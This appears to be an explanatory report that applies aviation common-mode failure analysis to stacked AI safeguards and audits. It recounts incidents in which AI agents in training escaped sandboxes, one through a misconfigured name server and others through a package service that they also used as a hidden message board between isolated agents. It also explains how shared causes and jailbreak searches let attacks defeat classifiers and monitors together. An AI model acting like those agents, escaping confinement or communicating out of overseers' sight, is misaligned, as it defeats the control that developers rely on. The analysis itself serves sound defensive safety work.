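OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth using alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to a restricted environment), safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that if one layer fails, the others are meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene.

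OpenAI relies on the four layers to different degrees at different stages. During training, when a model's alignment is still unproven, OpenAI relies mainly on confinement and monitoring. Once staff use the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, investigations of suspicious use become more important. An analyst should therefore count the layers that matter at each stage rather than start from four.

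One incident shows how a second safeguard can catch a failure of the first. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured name server, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Confinement had failed, but the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. Under the aviation method, it would have to show why one fault could not disable both.

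Anthropic describes four layers in an outline of its planned safeguards against misuse, each meant to catch what might pass through the previous ones. They include access controls, classifiers that act immediately and slower classifiers that monitor afterwards. When Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it expected that the initial version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind also appeals to defence in depth against misuse.

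None of these statements gives a failure probability for a layer or multiplies such probabilities together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes estimating the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk using risk tiers, safety margins and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It sets no numerical limit comparable to aviation's 10⁻⁹. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence, an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

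Other sources discuss the multiplication more openly. Yang identifies it as the usual justification for stacking checks on an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), discusses defence in depth under the heading "the Arithmetic of Independence" and covers where that arithmetic fails. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that agents built on the same model fail together so often that multiplying their reliabilities is invalid.

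The developers' documents thus avoid the explicit error, but they don't state how much of what one layer misses the next one catches.

### Counting layers as one until shown independent

The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. An AI developer could likewise claim no more reliability for a stack of safeguards than for its best layer, unless it can show that the layers fail independently.

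If three layers miss 10, 5 and 10 percent of harmful answers, at most 5 percent can get past all three, because the best layer stops the other 95 percent. This limit holds whether or not the layers fail independently. Multiplying the three rates, which assumes independence, gives 0.05 percent, a hundred times lower.

The 5 percent limit holds only if each layer works as well in the stack as it did alone. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their safeguards without the guard model, more attempts succeeded than expected from separate tests. A developer must therefore test both the separate layers and the assembled stack.

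Aviation applies the single-failure rule to catastrophic conditions, and AI developers could also reserve it for the most serious harms. Forbidding two filters for rude language from sharing a base model would be excessive. For safeguards against helping with a biological weapon, a reasonable starting point is to count all the layers as one until someone shows that they fail independently.

### A common mode analysis of a three-layer stack

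As an example, take an imaginary assistant that answers questions about biology and must not give instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. It has three safeguards:

- *Refusal training* teaches the assistant to decline such requests.
- *An output classifier* checks each answer. The developer made it by further training the assistant's own base model.
- *A monitor* from another company reads the whole conversation before the answer goes out.

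Their miss rates are the 10, 5 and 10 percent used above. The fault tree has one AND gate:

```
Dangerous instructions reach the user
└── AND
    ├── The assistant writes them
    ├── The output classifier passes them
    └── The monitor passes them
```

The analyst has to check each of the three pairs of layers for independence and ask whether one cause could defeat all three layers. Ghanem lists six kinds of dependency that AI systems can share, with ways to test for each. The table adapts some of these tests and also covers shared test sets and graders.

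| Shared cause | How it could defeat several layers | Layers affected | Possible check or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The classifier overlooks the same dangers as the assistant | Assistant, classifier | Rebuild the classifier on another base model and compare its misses |
| Training data | Public text describes a hazard wrongly, or an attacker has planted false text | All three | Compare data sources; plant harmless markers in public text and see which models learn them |
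| Teacher model | One larger model writes the refusal examples and labels the classifier's data, so both inherit its blind spots | Assistant, classifier | Ask specialists to relabel a sample |
| Test set | The developer tunes every layer on the same requests, so all miss the kinds left out | All three | Ask outsiders to write new requests |
| Grader | A grading model marks dangerous answers as safe, so the joint misses never appear in the results | All three | Ask people to regrade answers that every layer passed |
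| Input text | Coded or disguised wording confuses every model that reads it | All three | Give one layer other information, such as the account's history |
| Configuration | One setting, exemption list or outage disables both checks | Classifier, monitor | Switch off shared services in a test and see whether answers still go out |
| Team | One policy leaves out a type of dangerous information | All three | Have outside specialists review the policy |

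Buying the monitor from another company addresses only part of this. According to Ghanem, a different vendor's model has different alignment training and perhaps a different lineage, but vendors typically train on much of the same data. The monitor in this example also reads the same text and enforces the same policy as the other two layers.

The grader belongs on the list even though it doesn't process live requests. Like the shared processor in the flap system, a faulty grader can both help cause a failure and keep it from being detected.

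Configuration deserves as much attention as the models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test through an internal service that supplied software packages. 日本時事新聞 reports that they used the service both as a route to the internet and as a message board between agents that should have been isolated from one another. One shared service broke both separations, a weakness that a list of the models involved would not have revealed.

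A developer might also be running different models from the ones it requested. While collecting judgments for an experiment, Yang requested one version of Claude Opus but received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. A stack meant to use two different models could therefore end up using the same one twice, so the developer should record the version that answers each call.

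An analyst would not treat the assistant and the classifier in this stack as independent, because they share a base model and a teacher. If the developer could rule out the remaining shared causes for the monitor, the developer might claim 5 percent × 10 percent, or 0.5 percent. Until then, the claim stays at 5 percent.

Measuring the coincident-failure ratio that Ghanem proposes can refine that verdict. The ratio divides the rate at which a checker misses a system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. Suppose the classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous answers from other sources but 30 percent of those the assistant writes. The ratio is then 6, and the two layers together let through 10 percent × 30 percent = 3 percent of dangerous requests, whereas assuming independence would give 0.5 percent. A ratio near 1 would support independence, but only for the kinds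 of request tested.

The developer could then rebuild the classifier on another base model or let the monitor use evidence other than the conversation. It probably could not remove all shared training data, so, as in aircraft certification, it would have to record and justify the remaining exposure.

### Grading audits by independence

An audit is one more layer, and it too can share weaknesses with the system it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. One scale covers who controls the auditor, from the agent's own operators to a body that a regulator appoints and pays. Another covers whether someone could have altered the evidence, and the third covers what technology the auditor shares with the agent. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

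Each grade on the scale of shared technology has a beta factor. In the table, the agent and the auditor are each assumed to miss 10 percent of faults.

| Grade | Technology shared by the auditor and the agent | Beta factor | Share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| 1 | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | 0.70 | 29.0% |
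| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| 3 | No shared trained component, and a separate route to the data | 0.05 | 85.9% |

If a company withholds details of its technology, the audit can give a score of at most 1 on this scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise the rule as "unknown is not independent". Like the FAA, they place the burden of proof on whoever claims independence.

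The model also suggests that an outside auditor isn't necessarily more independent than an internal one. For the type of fault it handles worst, an external firm using the audited company's own model family finds and reports 8.9 percent of the faults the agent missed, compared with 51.6 percent for an internal team with different technology and well-protected records.

These percentages come from assumed beta factors, not from real audits. The 0.46 comes from Kohli's panel of nine judges, which assessed language tasks, and the 0.05 comes from the IEC 61508 range for computer hardware. The other two values are assumptions. The method has the same weakness as the points systems engineers use for beta factors, because the ordering is plausible but nobody has checked the values against observed failures.

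A high grade also does not mean that the audit covered everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification services whose tool stopped reading the pages at 74 web addresses when it reached its limit of about 8 megabytes. The resulting records could be genuine and securely signed but describe only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state what each record covers, separately from the grade.

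### Attackers, changing models and unstable rates

Ice can block every pitot probe on an aircraft by accident, whereas attackers deliberately search for prompts that defeat every safeguard. If a stack misses one random harmful attempt in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked. After that, the average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk. Anthropic considers "universal jailbreaks", which work on most questions in a dangerous field, the most concerning kind.

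Yang warns against relying on the good results for rules paired with a model judge when an attacker targets actions that both miss. If a shared base model has an open version, attackers can prepare such attacks more easily by practising on it unobserved.

Searching can also expose an attacker. If each blocked attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting the account suspended, about 5 percent of accounts would still be active after 300 blocked attempts. OpenAI looks for patterns across several accounts after release, and Anthropic uses stronger classifiers offline to find jailbreak attempts. Detection helps less if attackers can easily open new accounts.

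The model may also search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. These tests cover more than a fixed list of prompts, but they can find only weaknesses that those models can exploit.

Fault trees also usually assume constant failure rates, but those of AI safeguards are less stable. A safeguard's miss rate may jump when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Pan and colleagues add that reports of AI failures often omit how many tasks or tool calls took place, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

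Updates also make old evidence less useful. An aircraft type may fly for decades with few changes to its basic systems, while AI developers frequently change models, prompts and tools. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence "expires" with such changes and that developers must retest whatever the change affects. In a three-layer stack, replacing one layer casts doubt on the test results for two of the three pairs of layers and for the whole stack. Even if the new layer is more accurate, its misses may overlap more with those of the other layers.

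### Replaying the same inputs through every layer

AI developers can replay the same inputs through every layer, as researchers did to measure joint errors. This gives them a large advantage over aircraft manufacturers, who cannot repeat the same flight with each hydraulic system in turn, let alone thousands of times.

By the rule of three, a test without a single joint miss gives the following upper limits with 95 percent confidence.

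| Harmful inputs tested | Upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 560 | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

The first row matches the number of dangerous actions in Yang's test set, and a large developer could reach the second. The third row might be computationally feasible, but someone would have to establish that the inputs are harmful and varied. A developer learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one request than from a thousand different requests. No test of this kind could realistically support an aviation-style claim of 10⁻⁹.

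Replay can also show what kind of dependence the safeguards have. In the earlier comparison, a single cause that defeats every safeguard gave the same results for pairs as attempts of varying difficulty. With three safeguards and 30,000 attempts, the expected number of attempts that all three miss is about 320 for the single cause and about 140 for varying difficulty, a difference a test could easily detect. The developer would then know whether a fourth similar safeguard could help.

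The developer must decide beforehand what counts as a miss. One judge in Yang's experiment referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a success or a miss. The right choice depends on whether someone is available to review referrals and how reliably they do it, which Yang's data do not cover.

### When a correlated layer is still worth adding

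It would be a mistake to reject every layer that isn't independent. Suppose that the existing safeguard misses 10 percent of harmful requests, and a developer can add one of two others:

- *A similar safeguard* misses 10 percent overall, but half of the requests that the existing one missed. Together they miss 5 percent.
- *A different but weaker safeguard* misses 60 percent of requests, independently of the existing one. Together they miss 6 percent.

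The similar safeguard is slightly better despite its correlation. If the different one missed only 40 percent, the pair would miss 4 percent and the different safeguard would be the better choice. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques with different failure modes over more reliable techniques that fail in the same ways. This is sensible guidance for research, but a developer choosing a safeguard can compare the conditional miss rates directly.

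Yang's results show that both accuracy and diversity matter. The table shows how many additional dangerous actions each new layer caught when Yang added it to groups of three model judges. Each total covers four groups, so it can count the same action more than once.

| Added layer | Additional catches if a referral counts as a catch | Additional catches if it counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of rules | 31 | 86 |
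| Fourth model judge | 21 | 22 |
| Weak list of 50 text patterns | 2 | 9 |

On their own, the main rules missed about as many actions as a single judge did, while the weak list missed 86 percent. Although the list works differently from the judges, adding it helped less than adding a fourth judge.

An additional safeguard can also block legitimate requests. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, so the existing safeguard lets 10 through. The similar safeguard would stop 5 of those 10. If it also blocked another 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, that would be about 1,000, or 200 for each harmful request stopped. The weaker one would stop 4, and if it blocked another 2 percent of legitimate requests, that would be about 20,000, or 5,000 for each harmful request stopped. These rates are illustrative, but similar safeguards often block the same legitimate requests, which keeps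 additional false alarms down.

This comparison changes when there is an attacker, who has reason to look for the 5 percent of requests that both similar safeguards miss. A third similar safeguard may also catch few of the requests that the first two miss. Adding the different safeguard would still cut the joint miss rate from 5 percent to 3 percent if it remains independent of the first two.

Halving the number of harmful answers is well worth doing when each causes limited damage. If a single answer could contribute to mass deaths, neither 5 nor 3 percent is likely to be acceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model if further safeguards do not reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.
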